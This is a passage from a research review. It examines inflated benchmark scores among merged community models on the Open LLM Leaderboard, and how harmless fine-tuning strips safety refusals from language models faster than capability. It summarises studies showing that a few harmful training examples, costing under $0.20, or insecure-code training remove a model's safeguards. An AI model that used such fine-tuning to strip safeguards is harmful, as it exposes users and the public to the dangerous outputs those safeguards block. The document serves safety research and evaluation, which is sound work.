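Merging reduced the compute needed for such trials because it requires no further training. A user could combine two highly ranked models, try several merge settings, and upload the version with the best benchmark scores. Other users could then merge that model with another highly ranked one. One copy of the leaderboard's results on Hugging Face has a "Generation" column, with values from 0 to 10, that apparently counts the steps from an original model.

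Luck can build up along such a chain. Suppose each round compares ten equally good merges whose scores differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. If every new merge kept the lucky answers of the last, five rounds would add almost 4 points. In practice, merges probably keep only some of them, since averaging weights also changes answers. Real trade-offs can also build up, because each round can favour settings that help on the leaderboard's tests and harm something else.

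### What ConStat found

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, tested whether the scores of leading models hold up on similar questions. Contamination usually means that test questions have leaked into the training data. They define it by its effect instead, as a score higher than the model's results on a reference test would predict. This definition also covers inflation from choosing models by their benchmark scores. The method has four steps:

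1. Choose a reference test. It can contain reworded versions of the original questions, new questions of the same kind, or questions from another benchmark for the same skill.
2. Run 20 models from established developers on both tests and fit a curve that predicts the original score from the reference score.
3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's original score, and subtract this from its actual score.
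4. Repeat the calculation with resampled questions and models to estimate the uncertainty.

For example, if a model scores 60% on the reference test and the curve predicts 37% on the original, an actual score of 72% is 35 points too high. The curve allows for differences in difficulty, so a hard reference test does not look like contamination. In models the researchers deliberately trained on test questions, the estimates closely matched the true inflation (R² = 0.94).

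They then tested the three 7B models at the top of the leaderboard on 4 May 2024. The table shows the estimated inflation in points. ARC and SciQ contain science questions, HellaSwag and LAMBADA test whether a model can predict how a passage continues, and GSM8K and MathQA test mathematics.

| Model | ARC, against SciQ | HellaSwag, against LAMBADA | GSM8K, against MathQA | GSM8K, against new questions |
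|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment26-7b | 22.4 | 13.1 | 29.7 | 7.6 |
| Mistroll-7b-v2.2 | 22.2 | 13.0 | 29.3 | 7.3 |
| multi_verse_model | 22.1 | 12.1 | 29.8 | 7.2 |

The largest figures, for GSM8K against MathQA, are the least reliable because models had to choose an option immediately on MathQA but could work through the problem first on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi-2 had an even larger gap of 39.5 points, which Dekoninck and colleagues attribute partly to its training in written reasoning. The ARC result is more unusual, since no other significant ARC result exceeded 12.6 points.

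The comparison with new questions is the best evidence of inflation because it keeps the type of problem the same, but the size of the inflation doesn't show what caused it. The lower confidence bounds are about 3 points, which luck in selection could explain. Light contamination could also explain the inflation, since one training run on leaked GSM8K questions raised a Llama 2 model's score by 7.9 points. The original Mistral 7B, a common ancestor of community merges at the time, had an excess of 8.3 points on the same comparison. If the three models descend from it, they may have inherited some of their inflation.

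The three models are also probably closely related, so they shouldn't count as three independent cases. Two had identical scores on GSM8K, and the third answered only two more questions correctly.

Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection among thousands of models could explain the inflation. They warn that merging makes it worse because people often choose merge settings by benchmark score. But their method compares each model with other developers' models, not with its own parent, so a derivative that gained 22 points on ARC and none on SciQ would look inflated without having lost anything.

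### Inflation and rank

Contamination also affects official models. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) excluded four of its 14 candidate models after detecting contamination. Contamination doesn't change the ranking if it raises every model's score equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reused ConStat's data on 47 public models to compare their rankings on original and reworded questions. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A ranking on newly written questions correlated with the original at 0.972.

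The method could detect serious contamination, since one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K. However, the 47 models come from established developers' model families and vary widely in ability, so a change of a few points in a model's score seldom alters their order. Community models of the same size at the top of a leaderboard often have much closer scores. The result is therefore weak evidence that rankings of merges are reliable.

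### What the leaderboard's scores measured

The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. Its creators said the tests had become obsolete because they did not assess newer reasoning and agentic abilities. By then, the leaderboard's second version held results for 4,576 models.

Kearns used the results of 4,395 of them on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark to study what benchmark scores measure. An ordinary factor analysis, which looks for a few abilities behind many scores, found one dominant factor that seemed to mainly reflect model size. Kearns's alternative, which treats size as a separate cause of ability, fitted the data better. Its ability estimates also predicted results on unseen puzzles better than an approach based on scaling laws did.

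Large models beat small ones on most tests, so scores across the whole leaderboard can rise and fall together even if derivatives of one parent trade one skill for another. To reveal these hidden losses, the correlation between test scores (r) has to be calculated from derivatives of the same parent.

The scoring itself could also miss losses. For the puzzles, the software took the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the answer was always valid. A derivative that could no longer reply in the requested format might still score well. The second version of the leaderboard included IFEval, so it could detect some of the damage to instruction following.

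Scoring errors could also make a model look worse than it was. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its software had rejected correct mathematics answers in unexpected formats. The average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

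### How people choose models now

When the leaderboard closed, the Hugging Face user burtenshaw recommended alternatives such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. One user complained in reply that the alternatives covered only big providers' models, so hobbyists could no longer compare their own. In February 2026, Hugging Face launched Community Evals. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes it as a way for benchmarks to collect scores from model pages automatically. This makes scores easier to find, but a developer can still leave out the tests on which a model got worse.

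Most downloads go to official releases. The ten most downloaded language models on 30 September 2025 all came directly from their original developers (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*). Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, report that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of all downloads on Hugging Face. They tested over 2,000 models from four families on knowledge, reasoning, coding and mathematics questions.

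| Family | Derivative picked at random | Best official version | Best model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

A randomly chosen derivative scored 11 to 18 points below the best official version, so the official version is a sensible default. But the gap overstates what a typical derivative has lost. Many uploads were broken, and a limit of 50 tokens on multiple-choice answers could penalize models that reason before answering. Some derivatives also came from base models, which may already have been weaker than the best official version. Hitit and colleagues compared a much smaller set of derivatives with their own parent models and found an average loss of only 1.1 points.

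Luck may also explain why some of the top models scored so well. About 55 models outscored the official Qwen2.5 3B versions. If 55 equally good models with independent errors answered the same 2,500 questions, the top score would be about 2 points too high on average, which is more than the 1.6-point gain in the table. Mistral's 14-point gain is far too large to be due to luck.

The best Llama derivative at mathematics may have hidden capability loss. It raised the GSM8K score from 83.2% to 96.0%, and Kahana and colleagues describe it as Nvidia's official mathematics fine-tune. That description fits OpenMath2, which lost more than half of its parent's knowledge in tests by Harmon and colleagues. If they are the same model, someone choosing by GSM8K score would have picked one of the most damaged derivatives in that study.

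Model pages seldom contain enough information to spot such a loss. *PTMPicker* (2025) collected 543,949 models from Hugging Face and found that fewer than half had any text in their model card, the page that describes a model. Of the 24 winners that Kahana and colleagues identified across families and tasks, 19 had no performance results on their pages, and only two had results relevant to the task they won.

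Popular models have longer pages, but not necessarily more test results. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared 66,909 models and found that the most downloaded had a median of 451 words of documentation, against 234 for unpopular ones. Pages in the two groups reported benchmark results in their metadata at similar rates. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) warns that neither popularity nor good documentation guarantees better performance. None of these four studies counted how many pages report safety tests or losses relative to the parent model, so it is unknown how often developers disclose either.

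### Linking inflated scores to lost abilities

ConStat provides good evidence that some top community models had inflated scores. Those models may also have lost other abilities, but this is an inference from how fine-tuning and merging affect other models. Testing it would require knowing each model's ancestry and comparing its answers with its parent's on tests both on and off the leaderboard, including tests with harmful requests.

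Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* already holds 7,059 datasets from the first version of the leaderboard, and the copy with the "Generation" column also names each model's base model. Researchers would still need to run new tests, not listed on the leaderboard, on leading merges, their parents, and randomly chosen derivatives of the same parents. If the leading merges lost more on these tests than the random derivatives did, selection would be favouring hidden losses. If both groups lost about the same amount, the leaderboard would merely have failed to show damage common to derivatives in general. Records of how many merge settings each developer tried would help separate luck from real gains.

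## Does the same fine-tuning remove safety faster than capability?

Fine-tuning can remove safety faster than capability. In the clearest case, 25 updates on harmless data removed most of a model's refusals but only part of its exam score. The gap varies a lot with the model, the training data and the settings, and some fine-tuning removes capability faster than safety. For example, the medical Qwen model from *Spectral Unforgetting* lost almost all of its school mathematics but refused slightly more harmful requests.

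### Harmful answers after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made this problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama 2 7B chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 requests that break Meta's or OpenAI's usage rules, and GPT-4 scored the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5 before and after training.

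| Training data | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

The system prompt stayed the same before and after training, so it can't explain the change. Adding 250 refusals to the Alpaca data only lowered GPT-3.5's harmful-response rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Deliberately training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, had a much larger effect, raising the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

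These rates show that training on harmless data can damage safety. To find out whether it damages safety faster than capability, researchers also have to measure how the same training affects capability.

### One hundred examples

Guo and colleagues measured both safety and capability after training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for five passes on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. Their safety measure was the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests that Qi's group had written. With 20 examples per update, full fine-tuning on 100 examples takes only 25 updates. ASAM, the third method in the table, is training that favours weights around which the loss is flat. All figures are percentages.

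| Model and method | ASR: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Llama, ASAM | 6.2 | 63.3 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 59.6 | 35.9 |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
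| Qwen, ASAM | 7.3 | 32.7 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 73.3 | 61.9 |

Full fine-tuning removed Llama's refusals before its capability. After 100 examples, the attack success rate (ASR) had risen by 69 points, while MMLU had fallen by 14. After 5,000 examples, ASR was no higher, but MMLU had fallen almost to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The order is clear, but the point changes can't be compared as shares of safety and capability lost.

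The best evidence that fine-tuning removes safety faster than capability comes from Llama, trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose by 39 points, while its MMLU score fell by only 3. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 86.2% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but fell from 82.2% to 76.1% on an easy science test. General damage to the model can't easily explain this pattern. However, Qwen lost almost no safety with the same method and data, and LoRA training on 100 examples slightly lowered ASR in both models.

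Extra safety training before fine-tuning on the harmless examples did not prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained two versions of Llama on additional examples of refusals, one on 256 and the other on about 10,000, and both started with an ASR of zero. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, their ASRs were 85.7% and 59.6%. Another version, trained to refuse with direct preference optimization (DPO), went from zero to 67.0%.

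The loss also occurred with training examples chosen to avoid it. Earlier work had blamed harmless examples that push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should do this least. For the released Llama model, ASR still reached 52.7% with one method and 66.7% with the other, compared with 76.2% for random examples. For the version with the most refusal training, one of the selections led to a higher ASR than random examples did (70.6% against 63.4%).

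### Refusal as a late switch

Guo and colleagues propose that a model detects harmful requests in its middle layers, and that a narrow pathway near the output turns this detection into a refusal. Fine-tuning disrupts the pathway but leaves the detection intact.

Their first evidence comes from the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive a behaviour is to changes in the weights. For each harmful prompt i, they compute gᵢ, the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to one block of weights. The matrix is

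F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

and a small weight change Δ alters the behaviour by roughly ½ ΔᵀFΔ. The largest eigenvalue of F therefore gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. They made the same measurements for correct answers to science questions.

For refusals, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity, compared with 27% for science answers. The refusal pathway is described as low-rank because a few directions account for most of its sensitivity. Safety training cut the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold for refusals in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers.

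These measurements have other possible explanations. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so their gradients are probably more alike than those of varied science answers. The gradient of a log-probability also shrinks as the probability approaches 1. A model that confidently refuses will therefore look insensitive by this measure, and one that has stopped refusing will look sensitive again. The sharp rise in the last layer could be a result of losing refusals rather than the cause.

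Guo and colleagues also applied the model's final output step to each layer's activations to see which words scored highest at that layer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew in the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up higher. This is better evidence that something related to refusal remained in the model.

The next experiment used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another. Copying the last layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the reply begins, restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But the last layer's state feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word, so copying it nearly copies the answer, wherever the damage occurred. Copying states from earlier layers had less effect, which suggests that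 the damage is in the later layers. However, the later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's states at every other position, which would also weaken the effect of an early patch.

Other work gives mixed support for a late pathway. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* reports that three common kinds of safety training only minimally change MLP layers, one of the model's main layer types. This fits the idea that refusal is a small addition to an existing model. But in the medical Llama derivative that Chhabra's group repaired with SPECTRA, the refusal signal had weakened mainly because of changes in layers before the one they edited. The damage may occur in different places in different models.

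### Ten refusals restore the behaviour

The recovery experiments are stronger evidence that refusal survives in some form. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples brought ASR back to zero in both Llama and Qwen. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. So few examples could hardly have taught the models to recognize every kind of harmful request in the test.

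Guo and colleagues also made the fine-tuned models start their replies with an apology such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. In the Llama version with 256 extra refusals, ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. In the version with about 10,000, it fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. Refusals often start with an apology, so a model may continue in the same style without having detected any danger.

The reported results don't include how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. A model that had learned from ten examples to refuse everything would also have an ASR of zero. General scores mostly changed little, which is evidence against severe damage, but BoolQ fell by 10.6 points in one repaired Llama model and by 13.0 in the matching Qwen model. A chat model that refuses too much could still score well on multiple-choice exams.

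Capability did not recover along with the refusals. In one Llama version, MMLU had fallen from 66.5% to 30.6% after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, and the 50 safety examples raised it only to 32.7%. The models received no comparable set of exam questions, so this doesn't show that knowledge is harder to recover than refusal. Zheng's group also restored lost facts with brief retraining, so quick recovery is not unique to safety.

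### A control that only partly matches

A model learns to refuse much later than it acquires most of its knowledge. If recently learned behaviour is generally easier to lose, fine-tuning would remove refusal before knowledge, even if safety behaviour were not unusually fragile.

To compare refusal with other trained skills, Guo and colleagues taught the models either SciQ, a set of science questions, or MUSE-News, a test of knowledge from news articles. They then trained these models on 100 Alpaca examples, as before.

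| Skill and model | Before skill training | After skill training | After 100 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| MUSE-News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| MUSE-News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

SciQ is a poor match for newly taught refusal because both models could already answer over 92% of the questions before the training meant to teach them the skill. Llama got slightly worse during that training, so its later 13.5-point drop must be mostly a loss of ability it had before.

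Qwen's results on MUSE-News come closest to a fair comparison. The score rose by 7.3 points and then fell by 1.5, so the model kept about four-fifths of its gain. Refusal lost much more of its gain. On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, extra safety training raised the share of safe replies from 44.8% to 90.5%, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples cut it to 47.0%, removing about 95% of the gain.

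This is evidence of a real difference, but it rests on one modest gain in one model. In the other three rows, the Alpaca training left the skill below its original level, so any gain disappeared completely. A better control would be to teach the model something it could not do at all, such as answering questions about invented people, using as many examples as the refusal training and at the same stage. The same harmless fine-tuning would then be applied to both.

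### Random damage to the weights

Another way to compare safety and capability is to damage a model without training it. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to all the weights of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna models. Refusal stayed almost constant at first, then vanished nearly all at once. They called the stable region a "safety basin". Llama 2's scores on three MMLU subjects changed more gradually, so they concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

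One of their examples shows how much the direction of the noise can matter. At a moderate noise level, Llama 2 still solved a simple sum but began to write a guide to creating viruses. When they reversed the noise's direction and kept its size the same, the model refused to write the guide but no longer solved the sum.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for capability too. They scored models' written answers on MMLU, school mathematics and coding, and each ability stayed nearly constant before it collapsed. They attribute the disagreement with Peng's group to the choice of test. Peng's group based its scores on the probability of each answer, which can change smoothly while the written answer stays the same.

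In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, safety withstood about as much noise as basic ability, while coding failed at lower noise levels. Qwen's coding score fell from 88% to 74% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0035, and to zero at 0.006. In an 8B Mistral model, safety failed at much lower noise levels than basic ability. Even in Qwen, safety may have started to decline at slightly lower noise levels, since the safety score held constant up to 0.001, compared with 0.0015 for mathematics and MMLU.

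Llama 2 also seems to lose safety first. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that noise of 0.004 eliminated the model's refusals, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell slowly. The gradual decline is partly to be expected, because MT-Bench grades quality on a ten-point scale. Abilities therefore don't fail in a fixed order under random damage.

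### Why fine-tuning is different from random noise

Random noise is more like rounding error than training, and refusal after compression also varies from model to model. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, and Chen and colleagues compared several such directions with random ones. For fine-tuning, they extended the difference between the weights before and after training to show what would happen if the weights kept moving the same way. All these tests used Qwen2.5 7B, although the worst-case result also held for Llama and Mistral.

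| Direction | How they chose it | What failed along it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Noise in every weight | Coding first, the other abilities later |
| Official long-input version | Further training by Qwen's developers | Safety lasted about as long as under random noise |
| Alpaca | One pass through the data | Abilities failed sooner than under random noise |
| Harmful examples | Ten training steps | Safety failed quickly, other abilities survived |
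| Worst case | A search for the most damaging direction | Every ability failed at the smallest step tested |

Training on harmful examples can remove safety selectively, and so can training on code with hidden security flaws. Safety failed much sooner along the insecure-code direction than along the secure-code direction, while MMLU scores held up about equally well along both. The worst-case search shows that knowledge and mathematics are also extremely fragile in some directions, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't usually follow them.

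Given their distances, Chen and colleagues seem too optimistic when they argue that harmless fine-tuning should preserve a model's abilities if it stays inside the basin. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 moves a seven-billion-parameter model a total distance of about 251, while one Alpaca run moved it only 3.14. But the noise is spread over billions of directions, so it moves the model only about 0.003 along any one of them. The Alpaca run moves the model in a single direction, and about a thousand times further in that direction than the noise does.

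The basin's radius is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning is safe. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B never had the instruction-tuned model's safety training, yet it is at a distance of only 26 from that model, well inside the radius of 251. Ten steps of harmful training also destroyed safety along a direction in which mathematics and coding abilities survived.

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers every direction. If S(θ) is the average score, between 0 and 1, of a model with weights θ and random noise of standard deviation σ added, then

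S(θ_new) ≥ S(θ_old) − ‖θ_new − θ_old‖/(√(2π) σ).

With σ = 0.003, the bound becomes useless once the weights have moved about 0.0075. A stronger version of the theorem extends the guaranteed distance only to about 0.01. The Alpaca run moved the weights roughly 300 times further, so developers can't use the proof to determine whether such training is safe.

In *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Llama 2 stayed safe over a wide range when its weights were moved along the difference between its aligned and unaligned versions, but it quickly became unsafe when they were moved in the direction of harmful training. After LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples, however, only 2.4% of its replies to harmful requests were unsafe, so ordinary training didn't take this model far in the harmful direction.

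### Gentler training

Part of the safety loss comes from avoidable choices in training. Kim and colleagues trained three chat models on Dolly with ordinary settings, then searched for better ones, including learning rates and batch sizes. They also tested a moving average of the weights. The first three columns of the table show ASR on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the last three show scores on complex but harmless prompts, where higher is better.

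| Model | ASR: ordinary | Best settings | Moving average | Harmless prompts: ordinary | Best settings | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 88.6 | 80.0 | 87.6 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 | 82.9 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

Better settings removed most of the measured harm, but all three models also did worse on harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more often. Llama's score on MT-Bench rose from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10, which suggests that it hadn't simply learned less. Even the best settings only reduced the success rate of prompts designed to get around refusals from 57.5% to 48.9% for Llama and from 83.1% to 66.7% for Qwen.

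The moving average did better overall, but the proposed reason is doubtful. After every update, the method computes

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights.

Kim and colleagues say this retains safety knowledge from the original model. With η = 0.25, which gave the best balance in their tests, the original weights' direct share after ten updates is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. If they applied the formula as written, some other effect must explain most of the benefit.

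The choice of harmless data also mattered. After training on 15,000 examples from Orca, a collection of detailed explanations written by GPT-4, Llama 2 had an ASR of zero and a better MT-Bench score than after training on Dolly. Kim and colleagues considered whether Orca resembles safety data, but the measured similarity was too small to explain much. Orca's answers may be closer to what a chat model would have written, which would fit the evidence that training on such answers causes less forgetting in general.

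The settings that protect safety overlap with those that protect capability. Joshi's group prevented large losses of general ability with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Kim and colleagues also found lower rates safer, though they preferred larger batches. Guo and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, the rate at which Joshi's group saw those large losses, and the collapse in MMLU suggests that this was too high for capability as well as safety. Their LoRA results show that Llama can lose much of its safety while keeping most of its exam score, but that Qwen can keep both. Repeating the full fine-tuning at several lower rates, and measuring safety and capability after every few updates, would show whether safety still declines first when the rate is low enough to preserve general ability.

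## How much of the gap comes from the way safety and capability are scored?

Part of the gap comes from scoring, and in some comparisons most of it may. Researchers usually judge safety on a model's free-form replies but capability on multiple-choice exams. Fine-tuning damages free-form replies far more than multiple-choice answers, whether or not the test is about safety. Scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because in the short training runs by Guo and colleagues, safety still fell much faster than exam scores after both were put on a common scale.

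### Written replies and fixed choices

Joshi and colleagues, who found that a lower learning rate prevents most forgetting, also split their nine tests of existing abilities by type. Five require a written reply, including two that measure safety, and four offer fixed answers. At the highest learning rate, the average score fell by 20 to 49 points on the written tests, depending on the new task and training method, and by 3 to 8 points on the fixed-choice tests.

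The table shows the 7B Qwen2.5 model's results on seven of the nine tests, before and after SFT. Joshi and colleagues chose the runs that best balanced learning the new task with keeping old abilities.

| Test | Reply | Parent | After chemistry | After bar exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest (harmful prompts) | Written | 77.2 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| WildJailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals) | Written | 21.5 | 18.0 | 10.7 |
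| MATH | Written | 72.3 | 70.2 | 52.9 |
| Code | Written | 60.1 | 65.9 | 45.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Written | 73.3 | 64.2 | 50.4 |
| MMLU | Fixed choice | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Fixed choice | 47.9 | 45.4 | 39.3 |

After the bar-exam training, the WildGuardTest score fell by 12 points and the MATH score by 19, which suggests that the model lost more capability than safety. Comparing WildGuardTest only with MMLU suggests instead that it lost safety and kept its capability. After the chemistry training, the WildGuardTest and MATH scores both fell by 2.1 points.

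Some losses do show up on fixed-choice tests, such as the 8.6-point drop on TruthfulQA. It's also unclear from the written tests whether the model lost mathematical ability or became worse at setting out an answer it could still recognize. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to find out.

Guo and colleagues tested general ability with three multiple-choice exams, but tested safety by judging written replies. Some of the gap they found may therefore come from the difference in format, but we can't tell how much from those exams.

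### The same losses as retention

Guo and colleagues report attack success rates, where higher is worse, alongside exam scores, where higher is better. To make the two comparable, the table below converts them into retention, the share of the original score above the floor that remains after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues did not publish these retention figures, which are calculated here from their scores. The calculation counts every reply that the judge did not label unsafe as a refusal, and uses a floor of zero for refusal and 25% for MMLU. For example, Llama's refusal score falls from 93.8% to 24.6% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, so its retention is 24.6/93.8, or 26%.

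| Model and training | Refusal kept | MMLU kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 26% | 69% |
| Llama, full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 31% | 7% |
| Llama, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 59% | 92% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 39% | 91% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 45% | 52% |
| Qwen, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 98% | 95% |

After 100 examples, both models had lost a much larger share of refusal than of exam ability. After 5,000, Llama had lost more exam ability. With LoRA, Llama lost mostly refusal, while Qwen lost very little of either. So the difference in the short runs is real and needs explaining, but the ratio between the two losses is not constant.

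### What score means no safety at all?

Pretrained models refuse some harmful requests even without safety training, so a floor of zero is too low. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B refused 48% of harmful prompts before any later training, Qwen2.5 7B refused 35% and Mistral 7B refused 16%. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the LessWrong forum, reports an average refusal rate of 48% for three other pretrained models, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

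With a floor of 48%, the share of refusal that Llama keeps after LoRA training would drop from 59% to 16%, and after full fine-tuning it would be negative. The gap with MMLU would be much wider, but the comparison would be unfair because the MMLU figure counts everything above guessing, including knowledge from pretraining. Measuring both from the pretrained model's scores would show how much of the later training survived, but Guo and colleagues don't report those scores.

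The pretrained refusal rate isn't a stable baseline either. In a comment on the LessWrong post, one user reports that the pretrained model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare prompt, but all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. Many of those refusals were "incompetent", meaning that the model claimed it didn't understand or couldn't help.

General damage to a model can lower its capability score while raising its safety score. A model too damaged to write a useful sentence scores about 25% on MMLU, but its attack success rate should be near zero, which would make it look perfectly safe. This may be why Llama appeared to keep slightly more refusal after 5,000 examples than after 100, even though its MMLU score had collapsed.

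The choice of floor also affects the results of Joshi and colleagues. With a floor of zero, the bar-exam model kept 84% of its WildGuardTest score and 73% of its MATH score. But they mark the safety replies against labels in the dataset, and some of those labels may call for an answer instead of a refusal. If half of them did, a model that answered everything would score 50%. With that as the floor, retention on WildGuardTest would be 56%, and safety would have suffered more than mathematics. On WildJailbreak, where the parent already did badly, retention is 50% with a floor of zero and 6% with a floor of 10%.

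### Broken replies that count as harmful

Judges can also make the opposite mistake, scoring a broken reply as harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings and five passes through the data. They tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections and used Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, to judge the replies.

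Software can check the answers in four of the datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), science questions with a one-letter answer (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For these datasets, the table shows the percentage of replies judged harmful, using the version of each model that was most accurate on the new task.

| Trained on | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
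|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (parent) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Both Qwen models scored far worse on safety after training on ARC, partly because Llama Guard labelled many harmless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies and found that the models often answered harmful requests with a single letter, as if they were exam questions. A single letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so the researchers conclude that these labels reflect a loss of capability rather than a loss of safety. They don't give a corrected rate, so the real effect of ARC on safety is unknown.

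Other scoring methods can fail in the same way. The keyword test that Kim and colleagues used for some of their results counts a reply as safe only if it contains a stock refusal phrase, so a reply of a single letter would count as a successful attack.

This error can also make a safety method look better than it is. SafeLoRA compares LoRA's update with the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training, and moves the update toward that difference where the two diverge. The most accurate SafeLoRA version of the ARC-trained Qwen3 4B reduced the harmful share from 48.7% to 5.8%. But SafeLoRA also made replies after ARC training more coherent, so part of that drop may come from better coherence rather than safer behavior. On Science10k, SafeLoRA raised the harmful share for Qwen3 8B from 5.7% to 9.7% and slightly lowered accuracy.

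Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that safety scores can mislead. They recommend reporting the perplexity of the replies alongside every safety score, since very high perplexity suggests incoherent text. Their capability scores measure the task the models were learning, so the study doesn't show whether the models kept more of their old skills than of their safety.

### A different benchmark, judge or seed

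The choice of harmful prompts can determine whether a model appears safer or less safe after training. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on GSM8K, it gave harmful replies less often than before on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of risk, including unqualified medical or legal advice. It gave them more often than before on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 prompts chosen for clearly harmful intent.

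The study's two judges also measure different things. SORRY-Bench's own judge checks whether a reply complies with the request, while Llama Guard checks whether the reply is harmful. In models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harm. For the 1B Llama model, harm fell between the first and fifth pass through the data while compliance rose overall.

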